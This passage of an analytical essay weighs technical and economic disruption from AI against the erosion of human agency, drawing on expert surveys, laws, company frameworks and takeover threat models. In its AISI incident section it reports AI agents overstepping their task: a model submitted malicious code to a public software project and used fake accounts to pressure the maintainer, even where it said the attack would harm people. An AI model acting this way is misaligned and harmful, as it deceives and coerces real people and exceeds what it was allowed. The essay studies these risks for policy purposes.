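Ideas have always needed living people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas even when they harm the people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies later took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models could easily copy it.

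States need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may not give the order. Automated police would remove this restraint, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Citizens might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

Relying on one of these institutions for protection from the others could also reduce people's influence. If AI took most jobs, voters might persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but people would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Asking the government to protect culture from harmful AI would likewise give it more control over what citizens read and hear. AI companies could also spend their growing wealth on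 lobbying and advertising against any limits. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence, and possibly die out, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### What oil states suggest

States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test of this argument. Such a government can pay its army and keep powerful families loyal without taxing most citizens, so it has less need to give them a say. Several Gulf monarchies provide free health care and well-paid public jobs but allow little political opposition. Their citizens can live comfortably, which fits the idea that people can lose agency while being well looked after.

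South Korea and Taiwan had little oil and needed skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that their authoritarian governments therefore invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies about two generations later.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and did not find that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. Strong institutions may therefore survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. If so, democracies that write rules for AI wealth before it arrives have a better chance of staying democratic.

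But AI could free rulers from needing people's labor as well as their taxes. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, though many oil states hire foreigners to do much of this work. A government with capable AI and robots might need hardly anyone. Norway's experience is only mildly reassuring, since its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

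*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic step of the disempowerment argument unconvincing as stated. If people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. Competition doesn't obviously change that, because an owner can let AI run a business without giving it the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. And as long as people have most of the money, they also decide which films, books and ideas sell.

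This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose economic power, but it offers most people much less comfort. The essay accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated among capital owners, executives and officials. If a few thousand people controlled everything, nearly everyone else would have lost much of their agency. Who ends up in charge still matters for prevention, because laws to spread ownership would help against a small elite but do little about AI systems that nobody controlled.

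Even the elite might lose control if its power became a formality. The British monarch must approve every act of parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Voters and shareholders could end up in a similar position if they always approved what AI proposed. The essay argues that this would be fine, or even an improvement, if the AI was aligned, meaning that it really pursued people's interests. Such an AI might govern better than people do. Someone who cares only about welfare could accept this, but someone who values agency for its own sake would want people to keep the power to refuse and to use it sometimes.

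Aligned AI could also warn people about the drift. The essay questions whether the leaders of the United States, China and a handful of AI companies would lose power if each had a truthful, superintelligent adviser. There are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach an agreement and keep it. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

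The essay also offers the best answer to its own objection. In a world with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones, customers could choose the AI they found most agreeable, and many might prefer one that played down the danger. People who insisted on the truth would use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth would shrink. The satisfied users in the Claude study make this slightly easier to believe. A warning also doesn't end a rivalry, so a general who learns that automated weapons weaken civilian control may still want them if the other side has them.

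Economists might add that people can gain from trade with AI even if it does everything better. Someone who owns land will lease it to an AI-run business only if they prefer the rent to the land, so both sides benefit. But the trade may harm others, such as a tenant whose landlord sells the building to a data-centre company. People may also get richer through trade and still lose influence. If their income tripled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, their share of total income would fall from 100% to 3%.

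A gradual problem gives people time to respond. The essay suggests leaving most of the work on it until later, when people will understand the danger better and have more capable AI to help. But people may have less power to act by then. A general strike tomorrow would stop the economy, but it would only be a nuisance if people did just 5% of the work. Workers and voters who want legal guarantees therefore have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them.

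The drift also continues only if AI keeps improving and spreading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment and political conflict could easily interrupt that progress, for instance if a new government closed data centres or a war cut off the supply of chips.

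### How much could people undo?

Individual skills are probably the easiest to recover, because adults usually relearn a skill faster than beginners learn it. If people regained half of a lost skill within a year of practising without AI, the recovery rate would be about 0.7 a year. People who never learned the skill would need longer, perhaps a generation if schools first had to train new teachers. That is still much less than the break-even half-life of 83 years in the invented comparison with disruption. Dependence could last longer if people could relearn the skills but saw no reason to give up an adviser they liked.

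Shared knowledge is harder to restore once most experts are gone. In the knowledge-collapse model, a temporary ban on AI advice gives people a reason to study again, and general knowledge recovers. But with an elasticity above 4, the ban works only if the stock of general knowledge is still above a minimum. Below that, people gain so little from studying that knowledge keeps declining even without AI. Real societies have more ways to recover knowledge than the model allows, such as using libraries and learning from countries that kept their experts. A lost field might take decades to rebuild, but it would probably stay lost for centuries only if nearly every country had lost it.

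Lost influence over institutions could last longest, because people would need the power they had lost to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss effectively irreversible, but no society has gone through it, so there is no direct precedent to test their claim. Groups with few rights, including factory workers and colonial subjects, have won them before, but employers and empires usually needed their labour or obedience. This loss is also the least certain, since AI would have to replace people in most jobs and in government while laws, elections and owners all failed to prevent it. Until AI can do the work of the police, the army and the tax office, people can still resist by refusing to do it.

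## How each threat feeds the other

A worker who loses a job to AI loses a wage, which is economic disruption, and at the same time loses the power to refuse to do the work, which is a loss of agency. If the two threats usually arrive together, it may not be possible to separate their effects and say which is larger.

The two threats are distinct enough as harms to rank. A country can suffer a month of blackouts and keep its free press, courts and public debate, or it can lose its independent judgment while staying prosperous and keeping the power on. But each threat can make the other more likely and harder to undo, so they are much harder to separate as causes.

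### From lost jobs and crises to lost control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path from disruption to lost agency. AI displaces people from paid work, they lose autonomy along with their earnings, and eventually they may be unable to afford basic necessities. For example, a firm might replace a 52-year-old bookkeeper with software. She could no longer bargain by threatening to leave. She would live on a benefit, an AI system would decide whether she qualified for it, and she couldn't afford a lawyer to challenge the decision.

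A crisis can have a similar effect much faster. If an attacker's AI can take down a power grid in forty seconds, no human can respond in time, so the operator has a good reason to let a defensive AI disconnect whole cities without human approval. After the attack, few managers will want to be responsible for switching that system off.

Voters can hand over control too. In Germany, the Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after unemployment had passed six million. Eight months later, parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. Historians disagree about how many of those votes unemployment explains. The United States kept holding elections even though about a quarter of its workers had no job in 1933. Mass unemployment probably makes voters more likely to hand over control, but they don't always do so.

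The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes several ways AI could weaken a society's ability to respond to its problems. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of poorer people who feel abandoned. This conflict weakens the government. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust it, just as Covid's peaks left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. The people with the most power may hardly notice the damage. For example, those who use private hospitals have less reason to care if a faulty AI system closes a public one.

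But disruption can also make people guard their agency more carefully. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. A long payment outage might persuade a parliament to protect cash and require banks to practise working on paper. Resistance can also do harm, though. The paper argues that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the AI arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by all withdrawing their money.

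### From weakened judgment to worse failures

People who only supervise an automated system tend to lose track of what it is doing. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this being "out of the loop" and warns that such supervisors may fail to spot a fault or step in effectively when something breaks.

Aviation has struggled with this problem for decades. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and less than five minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand and recovering from a stall.

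Automation has also prevented many crashes, so some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose AI cuts the number of failures in a power grid by 90% but makes each remaining failure last three times as long. The total time without power still falls by 70%. This trade looks much worse if the failures that AI can't prevent are the largest ones, because a three-month blackout kills far more people than ninety one-day blackouts.

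*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) treats dependence on a technology as a background condition for later failures. A hospital that starts relying on an AI system to schedule surgery suffers no immediate harm, but a later fault in that system can stop surgery. The paper suggests that AI companies give users monitoring tools and ways to change what an agent does, so they can respond before a fault spreads.

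Lost skills can also slow the repair. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models recovery from dependence on AI with mathematics that also describes organisms that lose the genes for a job their partner does. Recovery takes longer when less of the ability to relearn survives. When the score for this ability is 0.25, a level the paper associates with individuals, recovery takes 28 abstract units of time. At 0.01, its figure for institutions that have lost their expertise, recovery takes 77.8, or 2.8 times as long. The paper recommends using apprenticeships, training and written records to keep an institution's score above about 0.10.

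An organisation could check whether this is happening to it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests tracking how well people work both with AI and without it. If their output with AI rises while their performance without it falls, they are losing the ability to cope when the AI fails. The paper also proposes trials in which researchers introduce errors into an AI's work and time how long staff take to notice them and restore acceptable performance.

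Poor judgment can delay recovery even when engineers know what to do. After a blackout, half the country might blame a foreign power and the other half the government, each with a trusted AI adviser whose answers support that view. Engineers could still reconnect the lines within days, but parliament might spend years arguing about whether to replace the failed equipment.

### An attack on software through a person

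In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

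The attack used manipulation, but it threatened technical disruption. If the maintainer had given in, the software's users could have run malicious code. The maintainer would have made one bad decision under pressure, but would still have been able to judge the next request. An erosion of agency would require many maintainers to lose that ability.

The agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set, so this wasn't clearly an attempted takeover either. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because AISI saw similar behaviour when the agent had the instructions it needed.

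The incident shows how erosion of human agency could make disruption more likely. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". A maintainer who had got used to approving whatever an AI reviewer recommended might never have looked at the code. Asking the model whether an action is harmful would not reliably replace that check. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, in conditions that ordinary users never have, so the incident is weak evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere.

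Gradual disempowerment is also hard to classify, because its cause is economic but its harm is lost agency. Classifying it by its harm, as a form of erosion, works better than grouping it with job losses by its cause. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages may disappear slowly enough for everyone to adjust, without any economic disruption. Preventing it may still have to start with jobs and ownership.

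### Does agency come first?

These links suggest an argument that erosion of agency is the worse threat, even if disruption does more visible damage. To recover from any harm, people need to notice it, judge what to do and act together. Erosion takes away these abilities, while disruption mostly leaves them intact. A society that keeps its agency can therefore rebuild a ruined economy, but one that loses it may be unable to repair anything, including that loss.

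The argument overstates how much recovery depends on human judgment. Automatic systems already restart failed servers and route electricity around broken lines, and better AI could do much more of this work. People would still need to notice if it did repairs in the wrong order, such as by restoring power to data centres before hospitals, but a few alert people with the authority to intervene might be enough. Human agency also can't reverse some losses, such as 100,000 deaths from a long blackout.

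Erosion is also unlikely to remove people's abilities completely. The Polish doctors who had got used to AI still found growths without it nearly four fifths as often as before. Even people who depend on AI advisers for everyday decisions will still notice a power cut. Erosion is more dangerous when the harm is hard to see, as with a slow build-up of bad loans or a benefits system that wrongly turns away one applicant in thirty.

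AI might improve collective judgment. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported on an AI that helped small groups of British people discuss divisive political questions. It used everyone's opinions to draft statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. If parliaments or local councils used such a tool well, people could become better at acting together while relying more on AI. They would still lose something if they could no longer agree without it.

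Outages and ordinary recessions leave human agency mostly intact, but severe collapse does not. A state that can't pay its judges, count votes or keep its schools open has lost the institutions through which people act together. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and the country had no permanent one until 2012. War caused that collapse, but a long enough failure of food, power and payment systems could do similar damage.

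Even if every premise is true, erosion may not be the larger threat. The argument shows only that erosion slows recovery from other harms, so its strength depends on how much recovery slows. In the earlier invented example, disruption has an expected loss of 0.6 and erosion has a 5% chance of happening. Suppose erosion makes the damage from disruption last 2.8 times as long, the ratio from the model of lost skills. If erosion happens, the expected loss from disruption then rises by about 1.1, to about 1.7. Weighted by the 5% chance, that increase adds only about 0.05 to the expected loss from erosion.

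If erosion instead cut the recovery rate from 0.1 a year to 0.002 and kept it there, it would add about 1.5, more than twice the expected loss from disruption itself. The case for putting agency first is therefore strong only if erosion almost stops recovery for centuries, rather than just slowing it. Whether erosion could last that long is the question of lock-in, which needs its own evidence.

### Catastrophes that accumulate

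In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, whose effects reach almost everything and keep growing unchecked. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society. The combined damage weakens society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

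Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-generated falsehoods have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

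Disruption and erosion both contribute to the collapse in this scenario. If institutions were healthy, the blackouts might be a terrible month that people later commemorate, and distrust without the blackouts might continue for decades and never cause a collapse. Distrust is much of the reason nobody could repair the damage, so it would be a mistake to count the whole catastrophe as technical disruption just because it began with a cyberattack.

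Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can spread around the world within weeks, but not that the world would fail to recover. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and had passed its earlier level by 2021, and the same connections that spread the virus also spread vaccines, money and advice. Her scenario needs some further reason why recovery would fail, and the most plausible one it contains is the loss of trust and judgment.

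Bales develops a related idea, the polycrisis, which is a set of crises that make each other worse. His threat model makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total damage will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assumes a starting world that AI has not yet transformed beyond recognition, where no single government or company dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI system has goals of unlimited scope.

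Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A small group could use AI to take power and keep it. Gradual disempowerment could leave most decisions to AI systems, which might then serve narrow interests or pursue goals such as economic growth at the expense of people's welfare. A hostile AI could also take over, and a polycrisis would make that easier. If a few people or systems already held most of the power, the AI would only have to take it from them. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more widely spread and a single strike gained them less.

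Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, though he accepts that AI might strengthen cyber defences or make governments more capable, and that dramatic early accidents might lead to better regulation. This focus is sensible for disaster planning, but it can't show whether AI's effects would, on balance, make each other worse.

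### Sharing the blame for a combined harm

When two threats make each other worse, we can count the harm from each in more than one way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disruption alone would cause 10 units of harm, erosion alone would cause 20, and both together would cause 60. The extra 30 units occur only when both threats are present.

When both threats are present, they cause 60 units of harm. Removing disruption leaves 20 units and so prevents 40, while removing erosion leaves 10 and prevents 50. These reductions add up to 90, more than the total harm, because each reduction includes the 30 units that come from the combination.

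A fairer way to divide the total is to add the threats one at a time, in both possible orders, and average what each one adds. If disruption comes first, it adds 10 and erosion then adds 50. If erosion comes first, it adds 20 and disruption then adds 40. Disruption's average is 25 and erosion's is 35, which sum to the correct total of 60. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

| Measure (invented figures) | Disruption | Erosion | Sum |
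|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happened alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Harm prevented by removing it | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Average over both orders | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Erosion is 10 units larger on every measure because each measure counts the same amount of the harm from their interaction toward both threats. Interaction by itself therefore can't change which threat is larger, but it can make the difference less important. Erosion is twice as harmful as disruption when each happens alone, but removing erosion prevents only a quarter more harm than removing disruption. Someone who heard that erosion was twice as bad might neglect disruption, even though preventing disruption would remove two thirds of the total harm.

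The ranking can change if one threat causes the other. Suppose erosion would never happen without disruption, perhaps because people hand over control only in a crisis. Preventing disruption would then save all 60 units, while preventing erosion would still save 50. If erosion had an even chance of happening without disruption, preventing either threat would save 50 on average. If the chance were higher, preventing erosion would save more. Deciding which threat to prevent therefore requires knowing how often one leads to the other, as well as how much harm each does alone.

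Disruption might also reduce the harm from erosion. If an early outage alarmed people enough that they kept practising their skills, both threats together might cause only 15 units of harm, less than the 20 from erosion alone, so preventing the outage would increase the total harm by 5. A planned exercise without AI might have the same effect with much less harm than a blackout.

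## How experts, laws and companies rank the two threats

Nobody has measured the expected loss from either threat, so people who must set priorities today rely heavily on expert opinion. Laws and company policies also imply priorities, because they determine what AI developers must test for, must report and may never do.

### The largest expert panel

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 people who work on AI risk, in 37 countries, to assess 24 risks. Following the Delphi method, the experts gave their first estimates in September 2025 and could revise them in October and again in November, each time after seeing the others' answers and anonymous reasons. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

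For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who gave 20 points to the top level thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no new protections against AI, and then assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

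These are the average chances of catastrophe for the risks closest to disruption and erosion:

| Risk | Nearest threat | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Both | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Technical disruption | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Erosion of agency | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | Erosion of agency | 12.8% | 5–10% |
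| Inequality and unemployment | Economic disruption | over 10% | 11% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Erosion of agency | over 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | Erosion of agency | over 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges are based on two general findings. Even with mitigations, every risk had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five had more than a 10% chance. The fifth of these was environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues did not set out to compare disruption with erosion, so the second column is only a rough guide.

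The panel's estimates lean towards disruption, but not clearly. Its estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%, higher than for any risk that falls only on the agency side. With mitigations, its estimate for unemployment stays above 10%, while its estimate for loss of human agency does not. But power centralisation is only three points behind weapons and cyberattacks, and each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. The 21% also covers armed drones and biological weapons, such as an engineered virus that could kill a million people without damaging any power stations, so it is not an estimate for attacks on infrastructure alone.

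Power centralisation means that the people who own or control powerful AI gain wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. It resembles the version of gradual disempowerment that even critics of the thesis take seriously. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. But the category also covers unequal incomes, so some of the 18% belongs with economic disruption.

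### A scale with no place for autonomy

The experts scored harm in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The first four fit disruption well. The areas for rights and democracy would capture some losses of agency, such as a rigged election, but none covers people's ability to form their own judgments. A generation that happily followed its AI advisers would suffer no injuries, lose no money and still hold elections, so its loss of agency might count as negligible on this scale.

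Panellists who rated loss of agency therefore often measured it by other harms, such as financial losses or deaths. One wrote that by 2025, uses of AI that erode agency had already caused losses of more than $10,000. Another considered suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support, but counting these deaths doesn't measure how much judgment other users have lost.

Saeri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with AI welfare, another of their 24 risks. None of the ten areas covered harm to an AI, and the experts' comments showed that they struggled to rate the risk, so the researchers left it out of their main charts. Loss of human agency fits the scale better than AI welfare, but its rating should be read with some of the same caution.

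The threshold for catastrophe is also much easier to reach for some types of harm than for others. Experts had to score a risk that could cause several types of harm by whichever type reached the highest level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. The financial threshold is comparatively low. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, it would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing. For erosion of agency to count as a catastrophe because of its harm to democratic norms, it would have to cause global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in.

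Commenters on both cyberattacks and scams put the catastrophe threshold at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years, and said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and scams were already catastrophic by that standard. Part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore probably reflects large financial losses from familiar kinds of cybercrime rather than events such as citywide power outages.

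The scale also treats a loss of $100 billion as comparable to a million deaths. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a 5% chance of lock-in would be a far larger threat than a 20% chance of losing $100 billion.

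The panel estimated the chance of crossing a threshold, which is only part of expected loss. The top level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, and the panel did not estimate where in that range a disaster would fall or how long its effects would last. An economic shock that lasted three years could get the same score as one that lasted thirty.

### Overlapping risks and separate panels

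"Dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, can't count as evidence for either side because it covers AI that is good at persuasion, manipulation and political strategy as well as AI that is good at hacking and designing weapons. An expert who feared a mass propaganda campaign and one who feared a national blackout could both have given it 30 points.

Five years is also a short time to judge a gradual harm. Saeri and colleagues chose the period so that experts could draw on existing trends, which is reasonable for planning. But one panellist described overreliance as a silent process that reinforces itself and becomes "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". If so, most of the harm would come after 2030.

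Another panellist listed loss of agency among their top concerns partly because people might have only the next five years to prevent the worst outcomes. That reason is about how soon people may need to act, and it could be true even if agency had hardly declined by 2030.

Panellists estimated severity only in fields they said they knew, so different people rated different risks. For example, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 66 in inequality and unemployment, and 127 in loss of human agency. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it, and cybersecurity experts and experts on autonomy may not exaggerate equally. The top five risks also had nearly the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

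One question avoided the problem of separate panels. All the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the same five years:

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that people see only what fits their existing beliefs and no longer share the same facts. It counts as erosion of human agency, as do most forms of disinformation and power centralisation. Three of the five leading concerns are therefore mainly about people's judgment or influence. The most popular choice appeared on only about a quarter of the experts' lists, so the experts were far from a consensus.

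Overreliance came eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may name risks that are prominent in public debate but outside their own field, or that they may care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits well because the definition of overreliance includes lost autonomy and weaker social ties, and neither has its own area on the scale. But chatbots were constantly in the news in 2025, so public prominence may account for part of the gap.

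The way the list divides the risks can also affect their rank. Worries about people's beliefs and autonomy are spread across five categories (false information, loss of consensus reality, disinformation, overreliance and loss of agency), while hackers, bioweapons and armed drones share one. Suppose that, out of 100 experts, 40 care most about people's judgment and divide their choices equally among those five categories, while 25 care most about weapons and cyberattacks. Weapons would get 25 choices and rank above each of the five, which would get only eight apiece. Adding the five totals together after the survey wouldn't fully solve this, because it could count the same expert more than once.

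All these estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. If every estimate were three times too high, the ranking would stay the same. But Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which would make disruption rank higher.

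The panel is evidence that specialists take both threats seriously, including the concentration of power, which gets less public attention than cyberattacks. It can't show which threat is larger over the long run.

### Longer horizons and different groupings

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate how severe 33 risks of every kind would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. These respondents evidently expect most of AI's harm to come later, which is another reason not to rely on a five-year estimate.

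The Forum defines that category to include harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, so it covers both disruption and erosion. Its narrower categories give some indication of how the two compare. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, ahead of cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth over two years and remained in the top ten over ten years. Unemployment and lack of economic opportunity were outside the top ten in both lists.

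This ranking puts false beliefs above hacking and unemployment. But the survey covers falsehoods and unemployment from every cause, including ordinary politics and recessions. Widespread lies may also mislead people without weakening their ability to judge. And the survey's ten-year horizon is much shorter than the century or so that erosion took to overtake disruption in the invented example.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on each risk but doesn't rank them. It lists cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. Each category therefore includes both disruption and erosion of human agency, and the categories differ in whether someone is trying to do harm.

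That division makes sense for prevention, because a company can ban a hacker or a propagandist but not a million people who each decide to ask a chatbot for advice. The division also helps explain why most of the rules that governments and AI companies have made so far are about attackers.

### What laws imply

The European Union treats manipulation as one of the worst uses of AI. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

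The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The system must have this effect, but distorting behaviour need not be its objective. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to exploit lonely customers without anyone planning it, though lawyers might dispute whether its techniques were "purposefully" manipulative.

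The law doesn't cover most other ways of losing agency. A chatbot that talked someone into buying an unnecessary phone probably wouldn't cause the significant harm that the law requires. An honest adviser that people gradually stopped questioning wouldn't break the law either, because it would use no forbidden technique.

The EU regulates AI in power grids, water supply and recruitment instead of banning it. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, protect them from attack, and design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. However, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that the EU has deferred these duties until December 2027 or later.

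In Europe, the ban on manipulation already applies, while the main duties on AI in infrastructure and hiring do not. Legislators can ban harmful manipulation without losing much of value, whereas a ban on AI in power grids would also prevent it from making the grids cheaper and more reliable. A ban is also easier to start applying than detailed technical duties, which need standards and inspectors. These differences in the law therefore don't show that European legislators think manipulation is the larger threat.

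The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to treating the two threats as equals. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must then assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, both close to what Rosenberg fears.

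Neither unemployment nor dependence is among the four risks. Signatories must also look for other serious risks, but they have more freedom to decide which of those matter. Here too, the version of each threat that involves an attacker gets more attention than the version that doesn't.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, focuses more heavily on disruption. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or help with making a weapon. The definition excludes a wave of layoffs or a slow loss of judgment because neither happens in a single incident. It suits a law about emergencies, but it is a poor basis for ranking long-run threats because it leaves out most of them.

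Legislators have started to address dependence mainly through rules for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, another California law has required companies to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that providers of human-like chatbots watch for signs of dependence and intervene, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These rules apply even when no one is manipulating the user, but they focus on children and emotional attachment, so they would do little for an accountant who can no longer do her job without AI.

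### What AI companies test for

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. It originally tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion but kept cybersecurity, together with biological and chemical weapons and AI's ability to improve itself.

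OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. It now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

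A gradual loss of agency meets almost none of the conditions easily. It isn't instantaneous, it might kill nobody, and researchers are still working out how to measure it. It could count as irremediable if it led to lock-in, but the company would then need evidence that lock-in was plausible and that a particular model made it more likely. A national blackout caused by a hacker meets the conditions much more easily, even though engineers might restore power within weeks.

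OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that persuasion is a small threat, because a framework for deciding whether a model is safe to release has to concentrate on things the company can test beforehand. OpenAI also made the decision before the experiment in which AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did.

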